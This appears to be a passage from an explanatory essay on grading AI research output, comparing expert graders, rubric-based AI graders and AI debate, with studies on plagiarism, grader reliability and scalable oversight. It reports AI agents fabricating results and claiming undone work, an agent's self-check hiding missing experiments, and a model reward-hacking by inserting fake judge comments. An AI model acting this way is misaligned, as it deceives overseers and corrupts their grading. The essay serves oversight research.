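Africa and Nguyen knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had already answered the question in his own way. Both also co-wrote the study that reports the agents' failure. Stephan Rabanser, a member of the study's core team, co-wrote one of the human papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of human control, and that this could affect how they design and interpret such a test.

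Judging by their reviews, neither author seemed determined to find fault. Both were impressed by the agents' literature reviews and ability to run hundreds of hours of experiments, and they found a few minor results interesting. The agents' first ideas resembled the authors' own early ones, so if the authors favored their own approach, that should have helped the agents at that stage.

Some of the evidence doesn't depend on the authors' opinions. NeurIPS would have rejected both papers unread because they exceeded its nine-page limit. The personas paper had no figures in its main text and cited 16 works, compared with 52 in the human paper. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, though it was more lenient than the experts and mostly returned a "weak reject". Its agreement with the experts is limited evidence that it is reliable, because both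 papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would also have been right both times.

Bias probably didn't change these two verdicts, since both papers would still have been rejected with one more point on the six-point scale. But it could easily decide a close case. Authors also can't grade blind in a direct comparison, because they would recognise their own paper. The OpenScholar team avoided this by not letting experts grade answers to their own questions, but those graders had minutes with each question rather than months.

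A sensible compromise is to let the authors find the faults and outsiders check them. Anyone trained in the field can judge whether Nguyen's complaint about the sweeping conclusion is fair. A remark that the experiments are "bizarre" is harder to check. Kirgis and colleagues have released the reviews and invite other experts to judge the agents' work, although one agent's paper has to stay private until the human paper on the same question is published.

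### The informed oversight problem

The experts in these studies had advantages that graders may not always have. GDPval's graders received the same reference files as the model, and Africa and Nguyen knew their questions better than almost anyone. But a model may have processed far more material than its grader has read, so it may have information about its answer that the grader lacks.

Christiano described this difficulty in 2016 as the *informed oversight problem*. His example was plagiarism. Suppose a model with access to a library has to write an original analysis. If it copies one from an obscure book that the grader has never read, the copy looks original and earns full marks.

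Arbital's *Informed oversight* gives a more exact version. The model produces an answer *y*. The answer's real worth by the grader's own standard is *U(y)*, and the reward the grader gives it is *B(y)*. Training pushes the model to maximise *B(y)*. This is safe if *B(y)* is as good an estimate of *U(y)* as the model could make, because the model then cannot exploit the grader's mistakes.

Suppose the model can either write an honest analysis, which the grader correctly scores 6 out of 10, or copy a brilliant one. The grader would give the copy 0 if she recognised it, but she mistakes it for original work and gives it 8. Training then favours copying, even though she applied the standard she intended.

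A more intelligent grader doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Arbital's example is a Sudoku puzzle with many solutions. The model solves the puzzle but hands in only part of its solution. The grader may be better at Sudoku and find other solutions, yet still be unable to tell whether this part belongs to a complete solution, only because the model didn't show the rest of its work.

The Sudoku problem is easily fixed by rewarding the model for handing in the complete solution. Other cases are harder. Arbital also imagines a model that produces pictures of cats, some with messages hidden in them. A commenter on the page points out that a decoded message proves a picture is bad, but there is no short proof that a picture is clean. Similarly, anyone who has the source can show that a text is plagiarized, but a writer can't produce comparable proof that an original text has no source.

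### Plagiarism in AI-generated research

Gupta and Pruthi (2025) tested something close to Christiano's example in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*. In an earlier study by Chenglei Si and colleagues, experts had rated an AI's research proposals as more novel than those written by people. Gupta and Pruthi suspected that some of the seemingly novel ideas came from existing work.

Gupta and Pruthi recruited 13 experts in language technology, mostly PhD students and recent graduates, and gave them 50 AI-generated documents. Thirty-six were new proposals that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote using a slightly cheaper version of Si's method. The others were showcase examples, four from Si's study and ten from The AI Scientist, a system that writes whole papers. They told the experts to assume plagiarism and look for the source.

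The experts scored each document from 1, for completely original work, to 5, for a method that matched one or two earlier papers step by step. A 4 meant that the AI had taken much of its method from two or three papers without credit. When a document scored 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi wrote to the source paper's authors and adjusted the score based on their reply.

The source authors confirmed plagiarism in 12 of the 50 documents, or 24%. Including the cases where nobody could be reached, the total was 18, or 36%. The confirmed cases included two of Si's four showcase proposals and three of the ten papers from The AI Scientist.

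One of Si's proposals described a way to measure how uncertain a language model is. The reviewers in Si's study didn't notice that it matched a 2023 paper step by step, with new terms such as "resonance graph" for the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix".

Christiano predicted this failure, and it happened to qualified people who were doing their job. But Gupta and Pruthi's experts, who came from the same field, did find the source. They differed from Si's reviewers mainly in their instructions. So expert graders can sometimes overcome their own ignorance if they have a reason to search.

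Gupta and Pruthi didn't ask their experts to examine human proposals with the same suspicion, so there is no human rate to compare with the 24%. People who have been told to find plagiarism may also see too much of it. In four cases the source authors lowered the score by at least two points. Source authors have an interest of their own, since it is flattering to be copied. But an expert with limited time can only recognise a source that she knows or manages to find, so Gupta and Pruthi regard their figure as a likely minimum.

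They also tested whether software could do the searching. They had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals, then had two AI models look for the copying.

| Help given to the AI model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The source paper itself | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| A search engine for papers | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| Nothing but its own memory | 1.3% | 32.7% |

GPT-4o may have done better from memory because it had written the disguised versions. Neither OpenScholar, which has a database of 45 million papers, nor Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, caught any of the 36 disguised versions that Gupta and Pruthi gave them.

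The hard part of detecting plagiarism is therefore finding the source, since recognising a copy is fairly easy after that. But every proposal in this test was a copy, so software that labelled everything as plagiarism would have scored 100%. The test doesn't measure how often these models would wrongly flag original work.

### More time, better access and AI assistance

Defenders of human grading can reply that these failures come from poor working conditions. Si's reviewers were not told to look for sources, and OpenScholar's graders worked quickly. Experts would do better with more time, access to the evidence and good tools.

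More time helps, but it soon becomes expensive. In GDPval, experts took an average of 109 minutes to grade a task for the first time, which Patwardhan and colleagues value at $86. Doing the task from scratch took 404 minutes and cost $361. Grading took about a quarter as much effort as doing the task, and a proper search for plagiarism would add to that. The authors in Kirgis's study took days to do their reviews, which is one reason the study covers only two papers.

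If experts can't check everything, they might check a few answers thoroughly and punish severely what they find. *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposes a reward scheme under which the model always prefers a permitted action to one that the grader knows to be forbidden, and applies it to Christiano's library. The points from the earlier example show how far penalties could go. The copy earns 8 if nobody catches it and 0 if somebody does, while honest work earns 6. Copying stops paying once the grader catches more than a quarter of the copies:

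*8 × (1 − 0.25) = 6*

If the grader catches only one copy in a thousand, the penalty has to be about 2,000 points. Training would then depend on very rare events, since 5,000 copied answers would bring only about five penalties. A false accusation would also take about 2,000 points from an honest answer. Severe penalties therefore make sense only when the proof is solid, as it is when the expert can compare the copy with its source.

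Seeing the model's working could reduce the grader's disadvantage. For the blood test, the expert would see which trial reports the model opened and whether it compared the dates. Kirgis and colleagues read their agents' logs and found five cases where a helper program had invented or misreported results. The main agent had caught all five, so the finished papers contained no sign of them.

Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, distinguishes between setting an agent's limits beforehand, watching it work, and checking its work afterwards. It considers all three necessary but finds shortcomings in each. A log can also be very long and may leave out what influenced the model most. Arbital considers letting the grader see the model's thoughts, but the grader would then have to understand how the model thinks.

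In a preliminary experiment, Gupta and Pruthi tried the seemingly simpler approach of asking models to name their sources, but the models mostly cited a few well-known papers. A model can reproduce a method from its training without keeping any record of where the method came from, so even an honest model might be unable to name the source.

Gupta and Pruthi's results suggest a sensible way for AI to assist expert graders. Software searches for possible sources, so the expert doesn't have to remember every paper in the field, and the expert then decides whether the work is a copy. Kirgis's study suggests a similar split, since the AI reviewers were good at listing faults and the human experts were good at deciding which ones mattered.

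In the blood-test case, the assistant could compare the dates and hospitals for all 28 pairs of the eight trials and flag the pair that overlaps. The expert would then open two reports instead of eight. But she would probably not check the other 27 pairs, so if the assistant flagged the wrong one, she would miss the overlap just as a careless grader would.

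## The case for AI models as graders

An AI assistant that can compare 28 pairs of trials for an expert could also grade the answers itself. Defenders of AI graders argue that it should, since good grading is scarce mainly because experts have too little time. An AI model can grade thousands of answers overnight, and the developer can use the same version to grade every answer.

An AI model also covers more fields than any person. *Joules-to-GDP* used a single model to grade work from all of GDPval's occupations.

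Both advantages have limits. *Joules-to-GDP* compared three AI graders and found that any two gave the same verdict 72% to 77% of the time. So even if a single grader is consistent, choosing a different one would have changed about a quarter of the verdicts. Gupta and Pruthi's plagiarism test also showed that a model can't always recall what it has read.

### What AI grading costs

In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) measured how much AI grading saves. They paid 208 people to write captions for 20 photographs each. GPT-4o and three graduate students then graded how interesting, effortful and accurate the captions were.

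| | GPT-4o | Graduate students |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $11.67 | $6,480 |
| Time | one day, including writing the program | 54 hours each, on average |

The $11.67 excludes the pay of the team member who wrote the program. At that rate, the 40,000 verdicts in a modest training run would cost about $110, while an expert would need twenty years to produce them. Grading a research answer takes much more reading than grading a caption, but AI grading would still be affordable if it cost a hundred times as much.

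Researchers may also do worse work if they expect an AI to grade it. Almog and colleagues told about half the writers that a person would grade their captions and the rest that ChatGPT would. Those who expected ChatGPT wrote longer captions, but the captions were worse for their length, whether people or GPT-4o graded them. If researchers reacted the same way, the AI they were compared with would win more often only because their work had got worse. Writing captions is very different from doing research, so this still needs to be checked. Organisers can avoid the problem by using work that researchers have already finished.

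### How an AI grader works

Most AI graders are general-purpose language models with written instructions, called a prompt. A typical prompt explains the task, describes what each score means, and then supplies the question and the answer. In *When AIs Judge AIs*, a review of the field, Yu (2025) describes three common formats:

- In *single-item scoring*, the grader reads one answer and gives it a score, such as 7 out of 10. No second answer is necessary, but the grader has to decide what a 7 means.
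- In *pairwise comparison*, the format behind win rates, the grader picks the better of two answers. AI graders can be swayed by the order of the answers, so careful organisers put the model's work first in half the comparisons.
- With a *checklist*, the grader works through a rubric like the one for the blood-test question.

How a program adds up a rubric's points can greatly change the result. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 615 questions from business school cases, with rubrics based on the instructors' own solutions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.4% when it got credit for each condition it met, but it met every condition on only 49.6% of the questions.

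Many designers ask the grader to reason step by step before it gives a score. They may also run it several times, because a language model chooses its words partly at random and can give the same answer a 6 on one run and a 7 on the next. Averaging the scores or taking a majority vote reduces this random error, but it doesn't remove bias. If a grader overlooks the shared patients on every run, averaging won't correct the score. Combining different AI models can help reduce bias, provided they don't all make the same mistake.

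Some AI graders are agents that can use tools to open the trial reports, run the model's code and read its logs, while an ordinary AI grader reads only the finished answer. Yu reports that in a test on 55 programming tasks, an agent grader disagreed with the majority of human graders 0.3% of the time, compared with 31% for an ordinary AI grader. For the blood test, an agent could look up the recruitment dates itself.

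### RAND's comparison of five methods

More elaborate instructions don't necessarily make a better grader. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five grading methods with scores that experts had already given:

- *Single rubric*: the grader gets the experts' rubric in one prompt.
- *Metaprompting*: an AI model first rewrites the rubric in more detail.
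- *List of items*: the grader gets a separate prompt for each item on the rubric.
- *Criteria decomposition*: an AI model splits the rubric into smaller criteria, and a program decides how much each one counts.
- *Prompt optimisation*: a program called DSPy keeps adjusting the prompt to reduce errors on practice answers, which an AI model wrote.

The experts had scored 235 school essays, 48 AI answers to biology questions, 70 records of AI agents trying to order DNA, and 596 AI responses to harmful requests. The table gives the average gap between GPT-4.1's scores and the experts', as a percentage of the scoring scale. Dev and colleagues didn't try every method on every kind of work.

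| Method | Essays | Biology | DNA orders | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 13.4 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 9.8 |
| Metaprompting | 13.1 | 12.9 | 13.3 | 43.6 |
| List of items | – | 14.4 | 8.6 | – |
| Criteria decomposition | 13.6 | – | – | 23.5 |
| Prompt optimisation | 20.2 | 12.2 | 18.8 | 46.9 |

The single rubric's error was the smallest, or within half a percentage point of the smallest, on all four kinds of work. Dev and colleagues suspect that the extra detail from metaprompting confused the grader, and that DSPy had tuned the prompt to fit practice answers that were unlike the real ones.

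Separate prompts can still help weaker models. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error on the biology answers fell from 26.3% to 15.5% when it graded one item at a time. Almog and colleagues switched to a separate prompt for each of three qualities because GPT-4o sometimes gave a caption the same score on all three and repeated the same reason.

RAND also asked three administrative assistants to grade essays and three research assistants to grade the biology answers. GPT-4.1 came closer to the experts' scores than the administrative assistants, while the difference between it and the research assistants was small enough to be chance. It graded 47 essays in 10 seconds for $0.19, while an assistant took five hours and cost $300. This very small pilot suggests only that AI can replace graders who aren't experts. The AI models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better.

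In RAND's comparison, the experts and the AI graders used the same rubrics, so it tests whether an AI grader applies a standard as an expert would. It can't show whether the standard describes good work. That question is harder to avoid in research, where nobody knows the answer in advance.

### Into the Unknown

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader on open research problems. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, supplied 15 problems in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Each scientist started from one of their own papers, proposed a follow-up they believed nobody had published, and set the conditions a follow-up paper had to meet. One problem was to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails.

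Nine AI agents each attempted all 15 problems, producing 135 submissions. The agents received the original paper, its code and data, and the full list of conditions they had to meet. They had internet access and no time limit. Each submission had to include a paper, the code behind it and the experiment logs.

The conditions fall into three groups. *Integrity* conditions concern honesty, such as whether every number in the paper matches the logs. *Completeness* conditions ask for the required files and records. *Sufficiency* conditions are the scientific goals that the scientist set. For each group, Lee and colleagues calculate a simple share:

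*share passed = conditions met ÷ conditions in the group*

Under strict grading, a submission passes a group only if it meets every condition in it, and it is *valid* only if it passes all three groups. A paper that meets 19 of 20 integrity conditions fails. Lee and colleagues also report a looser version in which meeting 90% of a group's conditions is enough.

The grader was GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, working as an agent that could inspect the paper, code and logs. It graded each submission four times, and a condition counted as met only if at least three of the four runs judged it met. Grading took 63 hours, or about 28 minutes per submission.

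None of the 135 submissions was valid. The table's third column combines completeness and sufficiency because both belong to the rubric for the scientist's particular problem.

| AI model | Integrity conditions met | Other conditions met | Submissions that passed integrity, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 83.6% | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 74.9% | 6 |
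| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 71.0% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 66.8% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 60.2% | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 52.9% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7% | 51.8% | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 44.3% | 0 |

In total, 114 submissions failed the integrity check. In 90 of them the paper didn't match its code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the paper claimed work that the agent hadn't done. Many submissions had several of these faults. Only one submission was complete, and none met all of its scientist's goals.

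Lee and colleagues also read the logs of 64 submissions and found that 58 of the agents had checked their own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for example, left four planned experiments off its schedule. It then wrote a program to check for missing experiments, but the program used the same schedule and reported that all 41 were finished.

### Could strict grading explain the zero?

Strict grading makes a low score likely even for fairly good work. An agent that met each of 20 independent conditions 84% of the time would meet all 20 in only about 3% of its papers, so the score of zero doesn't mean that every paper was worthless.

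The grader may also have wrongly failed some papers. We can estimate how often this happens by chance from a test in which GPT-6 Astra graded 52 submissions four times each. All four runs agreed on 88% to 90% of the conditions, which is roughly what we would expect if each run randomly misjudged 3% of them. With the three-out-of-four rule, GPT-6 Astra would then wrongly fail about 0.5% of the conditions that a paper met. A paper that met all 20 of its conditions would fail about 10% of the time, so random mistakes can't explain 135 failures.

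The integrity result is especially robust. Six of the nine agents had no submission that met 90% of the integrity conditions, so one or two wrong verdicts per paper would not have changed the result. But a grader that is consistently too strict would make the same mistake on every run, so detecting the mistake requires comparing its verdicts with human judgement rather than repeating the grading.

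### How well the grader matched the scientists

Lee and colleagues asked authors of the original papers to review three AI-written follow-ups to their own work. The follow-ups came from Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the scientists didn't know which was which. They answered three questions about each one:

1. Did it succeed in the research direction that the scientist had set?
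2. What major weaknesses would the scientist point out as a reviewer?
3. Did it come anywhere near the original paper in scientific quality or impact?

The team split the replies into separate criticisms and checked whether the rubric had an item on each one. Where it did, they checked whether GPT-6 Astra's verdict agreed with the scientist's. In each cell below, the first percentage is an average across papers, and the second is calculated from all the criticisms pooled together.

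| Question | Criticisms | Covered by the rubric | Grader agreed, where covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research direction | 41 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Major weaknesses | 133 | 97.0% / 94.0% | 80.3% / 83.2% |
| Quality and impact | 73 | 89.1% / 75.3% | 68.7% / 63.6% |

The rubrics covered 55 of the scientists' 73 criticisms of quality and impact, and the grader agreed with 35 of those 55. The system therefore reproduced just under half of the 73.

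The match falls because the rubrics list conditions that are necessary for a good paper but not sufficient. The first question covers those conditions, while the third requires an overall judgement that nobody tried to write down. One scientist complained, for instance, that the papers didn't tell a story or guide the reader through the findings, a fault that is hard to turn into a checklist item.

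Even a relevant rubric item may not cover a scientist's objection. In a materials science follow-up, the scientist objected that the paper summarised earlier work without explaining how that work had motivated the new method. The rubric had two items on this subject, and GPT-6 Astra gave credit for both because the paper compared its method with several earlier ones. The scientist accepted that the paper made these comparisons, but they didn't explain why the method took the form it did.

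The perfect match on the first question is less impressive than it looks. If the scientists' replies were mostly complaints, a grader that failed everything would have agreed with nearly all of them. The check is good evidence that GPT-6 Astra notices faults that scientists notice, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't fail papers for things a scientist would accept. Failing papers for such things is the error that could have produced the zero. A better test would include some follow-ups that the scientists consider successful.

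### GPT-6 Astra as grader and contestant

GPT-6 Astra graded its own submissions along with all the others, and ranked first. The scientists didn't review any of its papers, so their check can't show whether it graded them too leniently. AI graders often favour their own answers or those of models from the same developer, so an independent grader needs to confirm its lead. The main result doesn't depend on this, because even GPT-6 Astra's own papers all failed.

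Lee and colleagues chose GPT-6 Astra because its overall grades were more consistent than those of Claude Opus 5.5. Across four runs, GPT-6 Astra's overall grade stayed the same for 86.5% of the 52 submissions, compared with 57.7% for Claude. Claude was more consistent on individual conditions, but when its judgments varied, the differences more often affected whether a submission passed. These figures don't measure which model was right more often.

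### Moving the expert's judgement into the rubric

Sceptics can object that these AI graders haven't replaced the expert, because the scientists decided what a good follow-up required and GPT-6 Astra only checked the work against their list. If the list is wrong or incomplete, the grade will be too. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that a rubric generally doesn't catch false or unsupported claims on matters it doesn't mention.

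Defenders of AI graders can accept most of this and still reply that an expert's judgement is easiest to inspect in a rubric. An expert who grades 135 papers makes 135 decisions, partly for reasons she may never write down. In *Into the Unknown*, anyone who doubts the standard can read the 15 sets of conditions before any grading starts.

Claude Opus 5 drafted the task descriptions and rubrics from the scientists' notes, and the scientists then made 112 edits. One draft required an improvement on the "vast majority" of five test functions, a phrase two human graders might have interpreted differently without anyone noticing. The final version requires an improvement on at least four of the five and states how large it must be. Another edit requires the new and old methods to learn from exactly the same data, since otherwise the comparison would be unfair.

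The AI grader still has to use some judgement. Under one rubric, it decides whether the paper reads like "a journal-quality contribution", and an expert can't check that verdict just by reading the rubric. The disagreement about the materials science paper arose from the same kind of item. An expert inspecting an AI grader's work should therefore start with the verdicts on such items, and can spend less time checking whether a file exists.

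The rubric can also improve. Lee and colleagues suggest adding items based on the scientists' new complaints. If the expert who writes the blood-test rubric forgets to ask whether any trials share patients, the AI grader may give full marks to thousands of answers that count the same patients twice. Once she notices the overlap in one answer, she can add a line to the rubric and have the AI regrade them all.

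## The case for a weaker judge who hears opposing AI arguments

Before an expert can add a forgotten item to a rubric, she has to notice that it is missing. Another AI system could point it out to her. If that system earns a reward whenever it exposes a fault in the model's work, the grader only has to decide whether the fault is real.

Confirming a flaw that an opposing AI has pointed out is usually easier than finding it. For example, finding two trials with the same patients may mean comparing 28 pairs of reports, while confirming the overlap means reading two reports. So a grader who could not have checked the whole answer alone may still grade it correctly. This matters most when the model knows more than any expert who might grade it. Developers can get an equally capable opponent by running a second copy of the model.

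### The rules of debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, turned this idea into a game. Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, compete to convince a human judge, who is the grader:

1. Alice and Bob see the question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who gave the most true and useful information.

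The game is *zero-sum*, like the one between Arthur and Eva, so whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. Bob therefore has a strong incentive to expose Alice's lies, provided the two don't cooperate against the judge. After training, a user can take the opening answer without holding a debate.

The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues illustrate it with a photograph of a cat that only the debaters can see. Bob claims it shows a dog. Alice points to a small rectangle and says it contains the cat's green eye. Bob can't admit that, so he calls it a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob's story has to fit all the surrounding facts, so Alice can refute it with a single fact that it doesn't fit. Irving and colleagues played this game informally and found lying extremely difficult,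 but they say only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

### A debate about the blood test

Suppose a hospital will adopt the blood test only if patients who test positive respond to the drug at least 10 percentage points more often than patients who test negative. The eight trials are the same size. Six found a difference of 4 points, and the two that share their patients found 40. The model counts all eight trials and recommends the test:

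*(6 × 4 + 2 × 40) / 8 = 13 points*

The researcher has noticed the overlap, counts those patients once and advises against it:

*(6 × 4 + 40) / 7 ≈ 9 points*

The judge is a hospital manager who has never read a trial report. Alice defends the model's answer and opens with the average of 13 points. Bob, defending the researcher's, says that two of the trials have the same patients and that the average is 9 without the duplicate. Alice answers that the two reports have different authors and came out two years apart. This is true, but Bob quotes the lines that give the hospital and the recruitment dates, and they match. If Alice then claimed that the hospital ran two trials at once, Bob would point to the identical tables of patients' ages.

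The manager has to compare a few lines and agree that nobody should count a patient twice. She can ignore the other six trials because Alice and Bob agree about them. Under Irving and colleagues' rules, a debater can win by refuting a single point, so a short exchange can stand in for all the arguments the debaters might have had.

But if Bob misses the overlap, the 13 points will stand. The debaters also need to be about equally strong, since a much stronger one might tell lies that its opponent can't refute. So it makes more sense to have an AI system defend the researcher's answer than to have the researcher argue against the model.

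### How much a limited judge can check

Irving and colleagues support their proposal with a result from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a million. She then has to say how many are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice splits that half in the same way, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check Alice's addition and test whether that one number is prime, instead of testing a million numbers.

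A judge limited to quick calculations can check a solution to a problem in the class NP, such as a completed Sudoku. If she hears two perfect players debate, she can judge any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that she needs to inspect very little of the transcript. Irving and colleagues call such results analogies, because real debaters aren't perfect and real judges make mistakes.

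### Experiments with hidden information

Irving and colleagues tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits, using an image classifier that saw only six pixels as the judge. When the pixels were random, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to commit to one wrong digit in advance. But under that rule the judge chose between only two digits instead of ten. When the judge could name any digit and the liar did not have to commit, the honest debater won 74.4% of the time, which is a fairer comparison with 59.4%.

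Early tests with written arguments had mixed results. Debates of one or two turns between people didn't help judges answer reading questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) had more success with longer debates between skilled people, but not when GPT-4 replaced them.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) reported success with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They used questions about science fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judges couldn't. Each question had one right and one wrong answer, and two copies of GPT-4-Turbo argued for opposite answers in three rounds of up to 150 words per debater. Software marked which of their quotations came from the story. For comparison, some judges could question a single AI adviser that had to defend the wrong answer half the time, an arrangement researchers call *consultancy*.

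| Help given to the judge | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| None | 60% | 48% |

People who judged debates did almost as well as earlier readers who had the story, who scored 89%. AI judges who heard debates scored well below the 92.5% that AI judges achieved with the story. More persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in earlier tests with human judges, a lone consultant could also hide evidence.

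The blood-test debate resembles this experiment because the manager hasn't read the reports but can check a quotation. However, a grader often has all the documents and still can't tell whether the answer is right.

### When the judge can see everything

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared debate with consultancy on nine kinds of task, including mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images. AI models served as both debaters and judges. Debate beat consultancy on all nine, but when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone.

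Debate also beats consultancy easily if the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time. So Kenton and colleagues let the consultant choose its answer, and found that it convinced the judge equally often whether it was right or wrong. In a matching version of debate, judges accepted correct choices slightly less often than in consultancy but rejected wrong ones much more often. This is probably better for training, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

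In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) investigated when debate helps. One AI model wrote an answer to a programming problem or a visual puzzle and defended it. A second copy, the *critic*, agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The table shows how much adding the critic improved the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

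| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The last two changes are small enough to be chance, and the gain for Qwen3.5-122B fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge often only summarised what it had read. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in at least 67% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in at most 31% with one. Five pairings are too few to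 establish a rule, but a developer could test whether the critic is better than the judge, and whether the judge checks its claims, before relying on debate.

### AI critics for human graders

Almost all the benefit in Elasky and colleagues' experiment came from the critic's first statement. Later rebuttals changed few verdicts, so a developer who needs a grade could ask for one critique instead of a full debate.

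A human grader can use such a critic too. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained AI models to point out problems in code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the AI critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless". But the critics sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and made fewer of these false reports.

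The expert grading the blood-test answers would lose only a few minutes to a false alarm, because she could check it by reading two trial reports. A false alarm would do more harm if the critic's objection were too technical for her to check.

### Human and AI judges of debates

Khan and colleagues found that human judges were more accurate than AI judges, but their experiment used models from 2023. Two later studies tested whether debate can correct people's mistaken beliefs.

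*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people on claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy under consultancy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Consultancy lowered accuracy most among people who started with mainstream beliefs, from 63.4% to 55.9%.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues recruited 507 people for several experiments on unfamiliar scientific and technical topics, such as mirror life. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. The judges chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading a debate.

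| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. People gained the most, but most of the AI judges were far more accurate both before and after the debate. These judges probably knew many of the answers from training, so debate could do little to improve their accuracy.

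The human result is also weaker than it looks. The percentages imply a group of about 92 people, so the true accuracy after debate could plausibly be from 47% to 68%, which includes the accuracy expected from guessing. People who start at 41.3% would also improve if the debate confused them into guessing. The consultancy group started at 51.25% and ended at 48.75%, so guessing would not have raised its accuracy. The COVID-19 study is better evidence that debate beats a single adviser, because its two groups started with similar accuracy.

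### Debate during training

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found that training models to win debates made AI judges more accurate on a reading task, but training lone consultants to persuade the judges did not. The debate result is evidence against the concern that a judge who does well with untrained debaters may do worse once they have practised on her.

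In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used a weaker AI judge to train a model to solve mathematics problems. Alice wrote a solution, Bob criticised it, and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. If six votes went to Alice, Alice earned a reward of 0.75 and Bob earned 0.25. The judge never saw the correct answers, which the team used only to measure accuracy.

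Without Bob, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. Alice had learned to insert comments that pretended to come from the judge or from Bob, and did so in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. With Bob, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near its peak. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap:

*(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45*

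The improvement at the peak is small, but avoiding the later fall could matter more, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

Kenton and colleagues also tried asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions by the model. This led to reward hacking even faster than grading one solution at a time, which is a reason for caution about using pairwise verdicts as a training signal.

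In early runs without a word limit, Bob won almost every debate by writing long critiques, which the judge favoured. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but they could also prevent Bob from explaining a subtle error. When the team weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations and claimed that Alice had misread the problem. Letting Alice reply partly made up for the weaker judge, so rebuttals may be useful in training even if they add little to a single verdict. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but wrong arguments to be harder to detect on questions that, unlike mathematics problems, don't have definite answers.

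### Flaws that nobody can find

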